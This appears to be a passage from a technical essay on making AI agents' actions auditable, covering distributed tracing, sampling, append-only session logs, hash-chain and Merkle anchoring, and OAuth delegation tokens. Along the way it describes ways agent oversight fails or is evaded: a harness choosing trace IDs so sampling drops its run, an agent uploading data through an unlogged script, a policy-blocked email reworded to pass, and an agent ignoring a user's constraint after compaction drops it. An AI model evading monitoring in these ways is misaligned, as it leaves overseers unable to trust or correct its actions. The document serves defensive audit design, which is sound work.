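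A gateway can add its decisions to the tree as well. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from a project within Kubernetes (software that many companies use to run their servers), works through a case where an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The tool call is a child of the model call that requested it, the gateway's handling of the request is a child of the tool call, and below that is a span showing that a default rule denied access. The trace therefore preserves the failed attempt. (The proposal shortens its span IDs to eight characters. Anyone who copies its `traceparent` literally will break the trace, because W3C requires sixteen and tells receivers to ignore anything else.)

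### Why timestamps don't settle the order

All six tool calls in Ana's tree have the same parent, so the links show that her run made them, but not which came first. The times in the logs can order them reliably only if the clocks on instances A, B and C agree. The example has assumed so far that they do, but in practice the clocks drift apart.

Suppose instance A's clock is three seconds slow. Instance C logs Ana's export at 10:00:05.2. Her upload happens about two seconds later, but instance A logs it at 10:00:04.3. The merged log therefore shows the upload before the export, and a program that searches each run for an export followed by an upload would not flag hers.

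Sigelman and colleagues limit the error from mismatched clocks by relying on the fact that a caller always sends a request before the server receives it, and the server always answers before the caller gets the reply. If the harness sent the upload at 10:00:07.0 and had the result at 10:00:07.8, instance A must have received the upload between those two times on the harness's clock. Instance A's clock was therefore between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds slow, and the auditor can correct for it.

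The general principle comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1978 defined what it means for one event to have "happened before" another without using clocks at all. Writing this as $a \to b$, the definition has three parts:

- If $a$ and $b$ take place in the same process and $a$ comes first, then $a \to b$.
- If $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a \to b$.
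- If $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then $a \to c$.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. For Ana's run the definition gives a chain:

$$\text{C exports} \to \text{harness gets result} \to \text{harness sends upload} \to \text{A uploads}$$

The outer arrows represent messages between machines. Parent links establish these by matching each record on the tool server with the harness call that caused it. The middle arrow represents the order of two events inside the harness, which only the harness's records can supply. With the parent links and the harness's records, the auditor knows that the export came first, however wrong the clocks on A and C were.

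An auditor who has only the tool server's logs may have another way to order the requests within each run. After using the trace ID to separate the two runs, the auditor can sort each run by request number, because some MCP libraries number requests in increasing order. Ana's export is request 4 and her upload is request 5, so the export came first. Clients don't have to count upwards, though, so an auditor can't always rely on this.

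Lamport's relation also connects events from unrelated runs. Instance C handled Ana's export and then Ben's upload, so the export happened before the upload by the first part of the definition. The relation identifies which events could have influenced others, and the trace ID narrows these down to calls made for the same piece of work.

A trace is sometimes too narrow to show that one agent's run affected another's. If Ana's agent changes a customer's record and Ben's agent reads it an hour later, the first run may well have affected the second. But no request passed between them, so neither trace links to the other.

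### Names for agents, tools and conversations

Joining spans is easier than interpreting them, because each vendor could call the same thing by a different name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names. A span for an agent's work has the operation name `invoke_agent`, and one for a tool call has `execute_tool`. Several fields then identify what was involved:

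| Field | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent | Probably the same for both runs |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | The same for both runs |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool | `export`, `upload` and so on |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation | One for Ana's chat, one for Ben's |
| `mcp.session.id` | The protocol session | Empty under the July 2026 revision |

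None of these identifies a run. In practice the trace ID does that job, or the span ID of the `invoke_agent` operation.

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", so the names can change. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Software that already used an older version should keep producing the old names by default, so two services in the same trace can label the same thing differently. An auditor who searches for `gen_ai.conversation.id` and finds nothing should check which version the software followed before concluding there was no conversation.

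Old field names can remain in documentation after a protocol changes. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page still lists the session field, although MCP has dropped sessions. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a tracing package, published five weeks before that change, in which developers describe each call by its method name, tool name and session ID.

### Why one conversation may have many traces

The W3C describes a trace as the events that follow from a single logical operation, such as pressing a button on a website. A harness that follows this definition literally starts a new trace each time the user sends a message. Suppose Ana asks her agent to export two customers' records, looks at the file, and 20 minutes later tells the agent to upload it. The export and the upload are in different traces, and an auditor who searches each trace separately finds nothing wrong. The auditor needs the conversation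 ID to connect them.

Under the conventions, tracing software should fill in the conversation ID when it is readily available, which it usually is if the model provider or an agent framework stores the conversation. With a stateless interface such as Anthropic's Messages API, the provider may have no such ID. The harness's developers then have to create one and attach it to every span themselves, which the conventions permit but do not require.

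Even then, only the harness's spans contain the conversation ID, because `traceparent` has no field for it. A tool server receives two traces that appear unrelated unless the harness also sends the conversation ID, for example as baggage.

A company could avoid this by keeping one trace open for the whole conversation. But Ana might use the same chat all week for unrelated tasks, and the trace would then group all their calls together. If the company instead starts a trace for each instruction and records the conversation ID with it, auditors can group calls by instruction or by conversation. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to spans in other traces, so the upload's trace could link back to the export's.

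### Where the chain breaks

Trace context reaches the end of a chain only if every program along the way passes it on. Google had an unusual advantage because Dapper's code sat in libraries that almost every program used. Of several thousand applications, only 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed manual help. An agent's calls pass through software from several companies in several languages, and some of it leaves the work of passing on the context to the developer. Model Context Protocol's official Ruby library delivers the three trace fields to a tool unchanged, according to its documentation, *Server Context*, but the tool's author has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, supports tracing in tool servers built on version 1 of the official Python library only by modifying that library's private code. Version 2 passes trace context on automatically.

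Two programs can also both support tracing and still fail to share a trace. A gateway may write `traceparent` into an HTTP header, as web services have done for years, while the tool server looks for it in `_meta`. A further MCP proposal, SEP-2028, covers copying values from `_meta` to headers.

Gateways can break traces by reusing connections. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes this problem in ContextForge, its MCP gateway. Opening a new connection for every tool call is slow, so ContextForge can keep a pool of open sessions and reuse them, which IBM says cuts latency by a factor of 10 to 20. But the MCP library it uses sets the HTTP headers only once, when it opens a connection. If the gateway opened a connection for Ana's search and put her trace ID in the header, any of Ben's calls that later used that connection would carry her ID too.

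ContextForge avoids such false links by sending no trace context over pooled sessions. The gateway's own spans remain complete, but the tool server can't attach its spans to them. Pooling is the default, and IBM tells operators to turn it off if they need traces to reach the tool servers. However, the code sample in the documentation uses the pool only when no trace is active, which would make turning pooling off unnecessary, so operators should test what their installed version does.

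IBM describes carrying trace context only in headers. Putting it in `_meta` instead would remove the conflict, because `_meta` belongs to each message rather than to the connection. A gateway could then send Ana's and Ben's calls over the same connection with different trace IDs.

Work that continues after the reply is harder to trace. Dapper handled delayed work within a program by storing the trace context with the instructions for the next step. When machines pass jobs through a queue, the program that adds a job must likewise write the trace context into it. If a worker uploads 50 queued files in one operation, that operation has 50 causes, but its span can have only one parent. A developer must add links to record the other 49. MCP's long-running tasks raise a similar problem, because the spans for the work belong under the original call, but later requests to check progress have their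 own parents.

Retries are easier to trace, provided the harness treats a request and its repeat after a dropped connection as one tool call. The tool server's two records then have the same parent, and the auditor can see that Ana's agent meant to upload the file once. If the harness instead starts a new trace for the second attempt, the two uploads look unrelated in the log. An agent may also retry by changing the arguments or choosing a different tool, and Kube Agentic Networking recommends keeping the same trace ID for those attempts too. The auditor would then find the email that a policy check blocked and the reworded version that got through in the same trace, but couldn't tell from the trace ID alone that the second was a reworking of the first.

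When a call needs human approval, its two halves can be hours or days apart. A harness that is still running when the answer comes can easily reuse the trace ID for the repeated call. If it shut down in the meantime, it can do so only if it saved the trace context with the rest of the run. The server can also write the trace ID into the request state that the client returns with the answer, so that it can match the approval to the question even if the client starts a new trace.

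Organisations sometimes break a trace deliberately. A trace ID lets an outside service work out which requests belong together, so W3C allows organisations to start a new trace at their border, although it asks them to do so sparingly. A service receiving requests may also want to start a new trace, because a malicious client could send a forged trace ID and mix its calls with somebody else's, or mark every request for recording and run up the tracing bill. If the file-sharing site starts a new trace when Ana's upload arrives, the company's trace and the site's trace have no ID in common. The site could keep the connection by storing the incoming trace ID as an ordinary field next to its own, which would let investigators join the records later without the site having to trust the ID.

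### How often traces break

Alibaba has published large sets of call records from its own services. Darby Huye, Lan Liu and Raja Sambasivan checked them for traces whose records did not fit together into a consistent tree. Their research group at Tufts University, DOCC Lab, reports that discarding the inconsistent traces left 58.32% of traces accurately rebuilt in the 2021 data and 86.42% in the 2022 data. Their repair method, Casper, raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

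About two in five traces from 2021 were unusable before repair, even though one company controlled all the services involved. Repair recovered most of them, but the repaired traces are partly inferred. An engineer looking for a slow service can accept that, but an auditor who wants to hold someone responsible should know which links came from the original records and which ones software inferred.

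A trace is more likely to break when a request passes through more services. If each of 50 services in a row passes the trace context on correctly 99% of the time, the whole trace stays intact only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$).

Alibaba's rates don't carry over directly to agents, for which they could be better or worse. Ana's tree is wide and shallow, and the harness sends the trace context again with every tool call. If instance A fails to pass it on, the auditor loses only what lies below that call and keeps the other five. But an agent's calls often cross into other companies' systems, where a new trace is more likely to start. The harness is also a single point of failure, because if it sends no trace context, the services behind it can't join the run's calls.

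## When is a trace good enough to serve as an audit record?

Even when the harness sends trace context with every call and every service passes it on, the trace may be gone by the time an auditor asks for it. Engineers built tracing tools to find slow and failing services, which requires only a small share of the traces. An auditor usually wants one particular run in full, and has to be sure that nobody has edited it. Tracing software doesn't offer this by default. A company can add most of it cheaply, but any actions that weren't recorded will still be missing.

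### Sampling

Storing every trace is expensive, so many large systems store only a sample and discard the rest. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, 1% or fewer of a busy system's traces often represent the rest very accurately. A 1% sample is fine for estimating how long a typical upload takes, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether Ana's run sent customer data out of the company, because there is a 99% chance that the trace of her run was discarded.

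The simplest method, head sampling, determines at the start of a trace whether to keep it. The decision is usually based on the trace ID and the chosen percentage, so every service makes the same decision for a given ID, and the traces that are kept are complete. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5% as an example of a common rate. If the company keeps 1%, Ana's run has a 1% chance of being kept, and the chance that both her run and Ben's are kept is 1 in 10,000. A sample with no violations is also weak evidence that none occurred. Even if 69 runs had broken the rule on uploads, the sample would have only about a 50% chance of including any of them ($1 - 0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$).

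Those odds apply only if each run produces one trace. If the harness sends no trace context, each tool call starts its own trace, and the sampler keeps or drops each one separately. At a rate of 10%, it keeps all six of Ana's calls in one run in a million ($0.1^6$). It keeps both her export and her upload in one run in a hundred, and it keeps none of the six calls in more than half of runs ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$).

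A sampler that relies on the trace ID also gives some control to whoever chooses the ID. A compromised harness could keep generating IDs until it found one that the sampler would discard.

Tail sampling waits until a trace has finished, or seems to have, and then decides whether to keep it. This lets a company keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. Ana's run would meet neither condition, since all six calls succeeded at normal speed. The company could add a rule that keeps any trace with an export in it, but it can write such rules only for actions it already knows an investigator will care about.

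pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes the sampler in OpenTelemetry's collector, a program that gathers spans from many services. To judge a whole trace, the sampler needs all of its spans to reach the same collector instance. A company that runs several collectors therefore needs two layers. The first routes spans by trace ID, and the second holds each trace in memory until it can decide whether to keep it. So the monitoring system needs the sticky routing and stored state that the tool server no longer uses. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines.

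Incomplete traces are easy to miss. An engineer writing for DZone describes how traces with errors began to disappear the day the team went from one sampling collector to three. Nothing raised an alert, because the remaining fragments still looked like valid traces.

The default settings also suit web requests better than agents. The processor waits 30 seconds before deciding whether to keep a trace, and it holds 50,000 traces in memory. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so more than half of those turns would still be running when the processor decided. By default, it doesn't retain its decisions once a trace has left memory, so it may evaluate later spans on their own. Operators can set a maximum size above which the processor drops a trace immediately, and the longest runs would reach that limit first.

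*Trace Sampling 2.0* proposes keeping selected spans instead of whole traces. This saves space, but an auditor may not be able to reconstruct a sequence without the spans in between. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) describes a system that records every request but leaves the data on the machines that produced it until something triggers its collection. This works well for faults that someone notices quickly, but the machines eventually delete old data, and questions about an agent's actions may come weeks later.

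The easiest solution is to sample traces for debugging and send a full copy of them to cheap storage for audits. OpenTelemetry suggests much the same, and advises companies to consider not sampling if regulations forbid dropping data and they have no such storage.

### Spans that never leave the machine

A company that turns sampling off can still lose spans. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the library that programs use to produce spans, a program hands over each span only after the operation has finished. The library's batching component queues the span and sends a batch every five seconds, or sooner if 512 spans have built up. By default the queue holds 2,048 spans, and the library drops new ones when it is full. If the receiving system stalls, an attempt to send a batch can take up to 30 seconds to time out, but an instance that produces 100 spans a second will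 fill an empty queue in about 20 seconds. The library must also drop any batch that it fails to export.

The Go version of the library has an option that makes the program wait for space in the queue instead (pkg.go.dev). An auditor would prefer that setting, but it lets a fault in the monitoring system hold up the agent, so it isn't the default in a debugging tool.

Crashes do more damage than full queues. If instance A crashes two seconds after Ana's upload, the upload's span is probably still in the queue and is lost. If instance A crashes during the upload, the library never queues the span, because the operation hasn't finished. If the harness crashes before the end of the run, it never sends the root span, so the auditor finds six calls whose parent span is missing. The library can also send each span as soon as it ends, but this doesn't help with operations that never finish. A trace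 is therefore most likely to be missing the actions that were under way when something went wrong.

### A durable log with replaceable machines

A company can avoid much of this by making the log part of how the agent works. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers in this way. The service separates the harness from the sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude runs code and edits files, and from the session, an append-only log of everything that happens in a run. The harness can add entries to the end of this log but can't change earlier ones.

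Anthropic's first version put all of these in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers could see only its stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and an offline container all looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. Because the container often also held customers' data, Anthropic says it was essentially unable to debug.

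In the current design, the harness writes to the session as it works by calling `emitEvent(id, event)`. The log is stored outside the harness, so nothing in the harness has to survive a crash. A new harness starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event. Sandboxes are also replaceable. The harness sends a command with `execute(name, input)` and gets text back, as it would from any other tool. If the container has died, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error. If Claude retries, `provision({resources})` sets up a new container.

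Any harness can therefore take over any run, and Anthropic gets the benefits of stateless machines by moving the state into the log. The new design is also faster. Previously every run had to wait for a container to start, even if it never used one. Now Claude can begin as soon as the service has read the pending events from the log. By Anthropic's own measurements, time to first token (the wait for Claude's first output) fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile. The gain comes from skipping the containers rather than from the log, but it suggests that a full record doesn't have to make an agent slow.

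The log also makes compaction less of a problem for auditors. Messages that compaction removes from Claude's context stay in the session log, and `getEvents()` can retrieve any stretch of that log by position. An auditor could still read about Ana's export in full after compaction.

*Audit Log Integrity (Claude Managed Agent)*, by the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, gives the log full marks for completeness, immutability and attribution. These marks are weaker evidence than they sound, because LatticeFlow checked only the documentation of Anthropic's interface and did not test the service in operation. Every customer therefore gets the same score.

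According to that documentation, customers can't change or delete individual events. They can delete a whole session, and Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that this permanently removes its events and sandbox. Archiving a session preserves its events. If the support company used Managed Agents, it could erase Ana's entire run but not just the upload. An auditor who keeps a separate list of session IDs would notice that the session was missing.

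The restriction on editing applies to customers, not to Anthropic, which controls the storage and supplies the timestamps. Anthropic's *Session event stream* defines `processed_at` as the time the server recorded the event, which may be later than the action itself. The log also contains only what an outside tool sent back about its action, so if a tool server reports that it deleted a file and didn't, the session will preserve the false report. The log is therefore good evidence of what the harness sent and received, as long as the auditor trusts Anthropic to have kept it properly.

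Other companies' records also have gaps. In OpenAI's agent service, a trace covers one turn and a session may contain several, according to OpenAI's *Tracing*, so an auditor may need to combine traces to follow one task. OpenAI's interface also doesn't show customers whether OpenAI has truncated a command's output. GitHub notes that some events in its agent sessions, such as the one that marks a session as idle, are never logged and can't be recovered later. Losing an idle notice does little harm, but before drawing conclusions from a missing event, an auditor should check whether the log would ever have included it.

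### Writing the intention before the action

The order in which a harness acts and writes to its log determines what the log can prove after a crash. The safest order is to log the intended action, wait until that entry is stored, carry out the action and then log the result. Databases have long used a similar method, called write-ahead logging. Managed Agents records a tool call and its result as separate events, which makes this order possible, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the harness waits for the first event to be stored before it acts.

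Suppose Ana's harness follows this order and crashes at some point around the upload. An auditor can draw the following conclusions from its log:

| Entries for the upload | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | The harness didn't send the upload |
| Intention only | Either the harness never sent it, or it did and the outcome is unknown |
| Intention and result | The tool server gave the recorded answer |

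In the second case, the auditor at least knows to look for something, and the tool server's log may show whether the file was sent. A harness that writes only after acting leaves a much weaker record, because a missing entry could mean either that nothing happened or that the harness crashed before recording the action. Nian and colleagues point out the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, such as an approval step. They suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase, and treat this as an open problem.

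Recovery can also create duplicates. A new harness that finds an intention logged without a result can repeat the upload and risk a duplicate, or skip it and risk never completing it. In Managed Agents, Claude may have to make this choice. If a container dies just after completing an upload, Claude sees an error and may well send the file again. The service also automatically retries after some temporary errors.

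Tool servers can prevent duplicate actions with an idempotency key, an ID that the harness creates for each intended action and sends with every attempt. The server stores each key with its result, and if the key arrives again, it returns that result without repeating the action. MCP's request IDs can't serve as keys because a client has to use a new one for every retry. The server's instances must also share the stored keys, since a retry may reach a different instance, which brings back a little of the shared state that stateless designs avoid. An auditor can use the key to tell that two requests were attempts at the same action.

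*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research showing that an agent that retries, delegates or resumes after a crash could act several times on a single human approval, because each attempt received a fresh single-use token. To prevent this, the token issuer had to keep a lasting count of how often the agent had used each approval.

### How hash chains and anchors reveal changes

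Auditors also need to know whether anyone has changed the log since it was written. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can edit entries undetected. At level 1, they can't delete or reorder entries. At level 2, hashes link the entries, and at level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it. Their firewall, Aegis, reaches level 3.

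A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry $e_i$ contains the hash of the entry before it:

$$e_i = (\text{data}_i,\ H(e_{i-1}))$$

Suppose Ana's run has six entries and someone changes the fourth from "export" to "read". The fourth entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the fifth. Updating that copy changes the fifth entry's hash, which breaks the link to the sixth. But someone who controls the whole log can update every later entry and leave a consistent chain. Changing the sixth entry is easier, because no later entry contains its hash.

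Anchoring solves this by keeping a copy of a recent hash where the operator can't change it. If the operator sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect any later change to entries recorded before the hash was sent.

Hash chains are awkward to use with stateless servers, because a program needs the hash of the latest entry before it can add another. Instances A, B and C can share one chain only if they send their entries through a single writer or look up the latest hash each time. If each instance keeps its own chain, none of the three chains shows that Ana's export on C came before her upload on A. A harness that writes its own log doesn't have this problem, because all the calls in a run pass through it.

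### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a system that combines these techniques (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It intercepts an agent's tool calls and passes them through a single writer. Each event has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had drawn on, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

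The recorder groups events into batches, typically of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It hashes the events, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root. The root depends on every event in the batch. To prove that Ana's upload was among 100 events, the company needs to supply only the upload's record and seven other hashes, from which an auditor can recompute the root. The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

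$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, and $R_t$ is the value that the recorder publishes on a blockchain. The blockchain never receives the events. The company can encrypt their contents under separate keys, so it could decrypt Ana's upload for an auditor without revealing anything about Ben's.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of changes they detected as they added each layer.

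| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two conflicting logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final event. Merkle trees did, because the recorder had already stored the event's hash when it closed the batch, but they don't protect a batch that is still open. With batches of 100 and one event per second, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. Only the anchor exposed conflicting logs. Without it, the company could keep one log with Ana's upload and one without, and show whichever suited it. Nobody tried to find a cleverer attack, so these results mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts.

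The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The workloads were mostly synthetic, with only 38 events from real coding agents, but the figures are low enough that a fairly large error wouldn't matter. Aegis's delay of 8.3 milliseconds is much longer because it includes a network request and a policy check.

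Separate fields also made the records easier to search. In a simulated incident, searching the plain log's text for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant event. A mature logging product would probably have done better than the plain log.

Most companies don't need a blockchain to make a trace good enough for an audit. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and that two organisations with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a public log. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust.

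### Recording what happens inside the harness

Aegis and the flight recorder both focus on tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures start earlier, when the harness moves information from one place to another. Suppose Ana tells her agent never to send customer data outside the company. The conversation grows long, compaction drops her instruction, and the agent uploads the file. An auditor with a flawless record of tool calls would see the upload but couldn't tell why the agent had ignored her. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average.

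They define eight points at which the harness should write a record: when it reads something from outside, assembles a prompt, compacts the conversation, writes to long-term memory, merges memories, acts, returns to an earlier state, or delegates to another agent. Each record contains hashes of the input and output, labels for how far the source can be trusted, the authorization in force, and the hash of the previous record. In Ana's case, the compaction record would list her instruction as dropped.

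When an agent returns to an earlier state, something can go wrong that a self-contained request doesn't reveal. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of model servers that had kept intermediate calculations from an abandoned line of work. Those calculations changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request, so an auditor who had only the request couldn't have explained those decisions. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep state for each session, so a stateless design should make the auditor's job easier in this respect.

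Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a dropped instruction or a reused approval. They compared the records with ordinary OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of only tool calls.

| Record | Faulty runs detected (of 120) | Harmless runs flagged (of 120) | Faulty step identified (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 28 | 42 | 13 |
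| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Their records, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Their records, with a model's checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary traces, because the planted faults involve the very fields that the new records add. A trace with no count of how often an agent has used an approval can't show that it used one twice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many real failures each method would catch. Shah and Kathrotia ran a more useful test by removing fields from their own records. With the full records, they could identify the faulty step in 98.3% of faulty runs. That fell to 48.3% without the links from inputs to outputs, 65.0% without the authorization and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the before-and-after lists for compaction.

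The fixed checks are fast, with median times of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds at seven of the eight points and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A thousand records take up about half a megabyte, because they hold hashes and pointers while the full text is stored separately. The remaining checks need a language model to judge whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing, and nobody has yet measured what resources this takes or how well it works on real failures.

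### Actions that nobody logged

These techniques protect only entries that exist. Suppose Ana's agent can run commands on her computer, and it uploads the file with a short script instead of calling the tool server. A recorder that covers only calls to tool servers would not record the upload, so the log would pass every check without containing it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Deleting a whole batch is detectable because the next one no longer links to anything, but an event that never entered its batch leaves no sign. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator can't rewrite the stored records. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't cover actions taken through unlogged channels.

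Ways to bypass a recorder may be common. Nian and colleagues report that they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, of which 269 were critical. In 64% of them, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model, which can let an agent run commands or send data out. They used their own scanner, which looked for security flaws rather than missing log entries, so the figures are only indirect evidence.

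Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that can prove which software it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the gateway was unmodified and had recording switched on. They haven't built this, and some side channels would remain.

When records are missing, investigators can sometimes recover a little information from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units to the right agent without logs. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with about 4% at most for other methods. The method can show which agent wrote a passage, but not whether a file left the company.

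Comparing logs from different parties is a more practical check. If the harness and the tool server each logged six calls for Ana's run, with matching parent IDs, anyone hiding a seventh must have kept it out of both logs. If the tool server logged a call that the harness didn't, either the harness lost a record or something else made the call with the harness's credentials. The comparison is most convincing when different organisations control the two logs. It would still miss the script on Ana's computer, which only the file-sharing site or the company's network logs could reveal.

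## How can an action be tied to an agent, a user and a task?

Even a complete log that is protected from tampering may not identify who was behind an action. Every entry in the support company's log has an account name, but Ana's agent and Ben's agent use the same account. The company has to decide which identities to record, and then needs a way to prove them on every request, because a stateless server doesn't retain login information between requests.

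### The identities behind one call

| Identity | In Ana's run | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person or organisation | Ana, at the support company | Find out whose authority the agent used |
| Agent product and version | The support agent, version 12 | Check whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Running copy | The harness process that started at 10:00 | Find or stop the copy that misbehaved |
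| Task | Ana's instruction to export two customers' records | Separate two jobs that Ana set on the same day |
| Subagent | The helper that made the upload | Find the conversation that led to the upload |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares a running AI system, which it calls an instance, to an aircraft. A plane's tail number leads to that plane's maintenance and incident history, and an instance's ID could lead to the instance's history after a complaint. The paper notes that user accounts can't distinguish two systems that belong to the same user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends IDs that distinguish identical copies and subagents as well as types of agent.

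### A complete log with one account

Suppose the 11th call had deleted a customer's record instead of a temporary file, and both runs had read that record earlier. The end of the tool server's combined log would look like this:

| Arrival | Instance | Tool | Target | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | B | delete | customer 1187 | `support-agent` |
| 12th | C | delete | exported file | `support-agent` |

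An auditor can't tell from this log whether Ana's run or Ben's deleted the customer, even though nothing is missing from it and the server authenticated the account on both calls. If the harness sends trace context, the trace ID links the 11th call to Ana's run, and the harness's records link that run to Ana. The evidence against her then depends entirely on an ID the harness supplied and a log it kept.

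The company could have the agent log in with Ana's password. That would separate her run from Ben's, but then nobody could tell whether Ana or the agent had deleted something.

### Tokens that name both Ana and her agent

OAuth is a standard that lets an app request access to a user's data, such as a calendar. If the user agrees, an authorization server issues an access token, which the app attaches to each request. Many of these tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short lists of fields, called claims, signed by the issuer. Any instance that has the issuer's public key can check the signature, so instances A, B and C don't need a shared record of who has logged in. MCP uses OAuth in this way for servers that require a login. Alexander notes that a few servers used to tie each session to a user as a defence, which is unnecessary once a server authenticates every request.

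With an ordinary token for Ana, the agent would still look exactly like Ana to the tool server. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, call this impersonation. They contrast it with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The support company could get such a token as follows:

1. Ana signs in, and the company's login service issues a token with `ana` as its subject. A `may_act` claim in the token names `support-agent` as a program that may act for her.
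2. The harness already has its own token, with `support-agent` as the subject.
3. The harness sends both to the login service, with Ana's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`, and asks for a token that the tool server will accept.
4. The login service checks both tokens and the `may_act` claim, and issues a new token.

The new token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
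  "aud": "tool-server",
  "exp": 1785232860,
  "scope": "export upload delete",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` claim names the issuer, `aud` names the service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the time it expires. `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. If the harness had sent only Ana's token, the result would have had to be an impersonation token.

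The tool server also has to query the customer database. It can exchange the token it received for one that the database will accept, and the login service adds a layer to the `act` claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1785232860,
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the program making the current call, and the inner one identifies the program that acted before it. The database can then log that the tool server ran the query for the support agent, which was acting for Ana. This works only if the database, or a program in front of it, can read these tokens. The log should keep the claims rather than the token, since anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires.

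The agent's name in these tokens is still the same for every run, so two of Ana's tasks would look alike. The company can solve this by getting a new token for each run, with an actor name such as `support-agent/run-4bf9`. Any instance's log line would then be enough to identify the person, the agent and the run, without the harness's log.

### How far to trust the chain

Jones and colleagues require a service to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the database could record that the support agent was involved but couldn't refuse the query for that reason. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that copying earlier actors into a new token doesn't mean the issuer has independently authenticated them. If a chain passes through several companies' login services, a faulty service could drop the support agent from the chain, and the final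 signature would still be valid.

McGuinness illustrates such a chain with a user, Alice, whose agent books a business trip. The request passes from her employer to a booking company and then to that company's internal tools. Each organisation issues its own token. Alice remains the subject, while the current actor changes from her agent to the booking tool. His draft would require every actor's entry to include the naming system it comes from, because two companies might both have a program called `booking-agent`. It also recommends a label for the kind of actor, such as a service or an AI agent.

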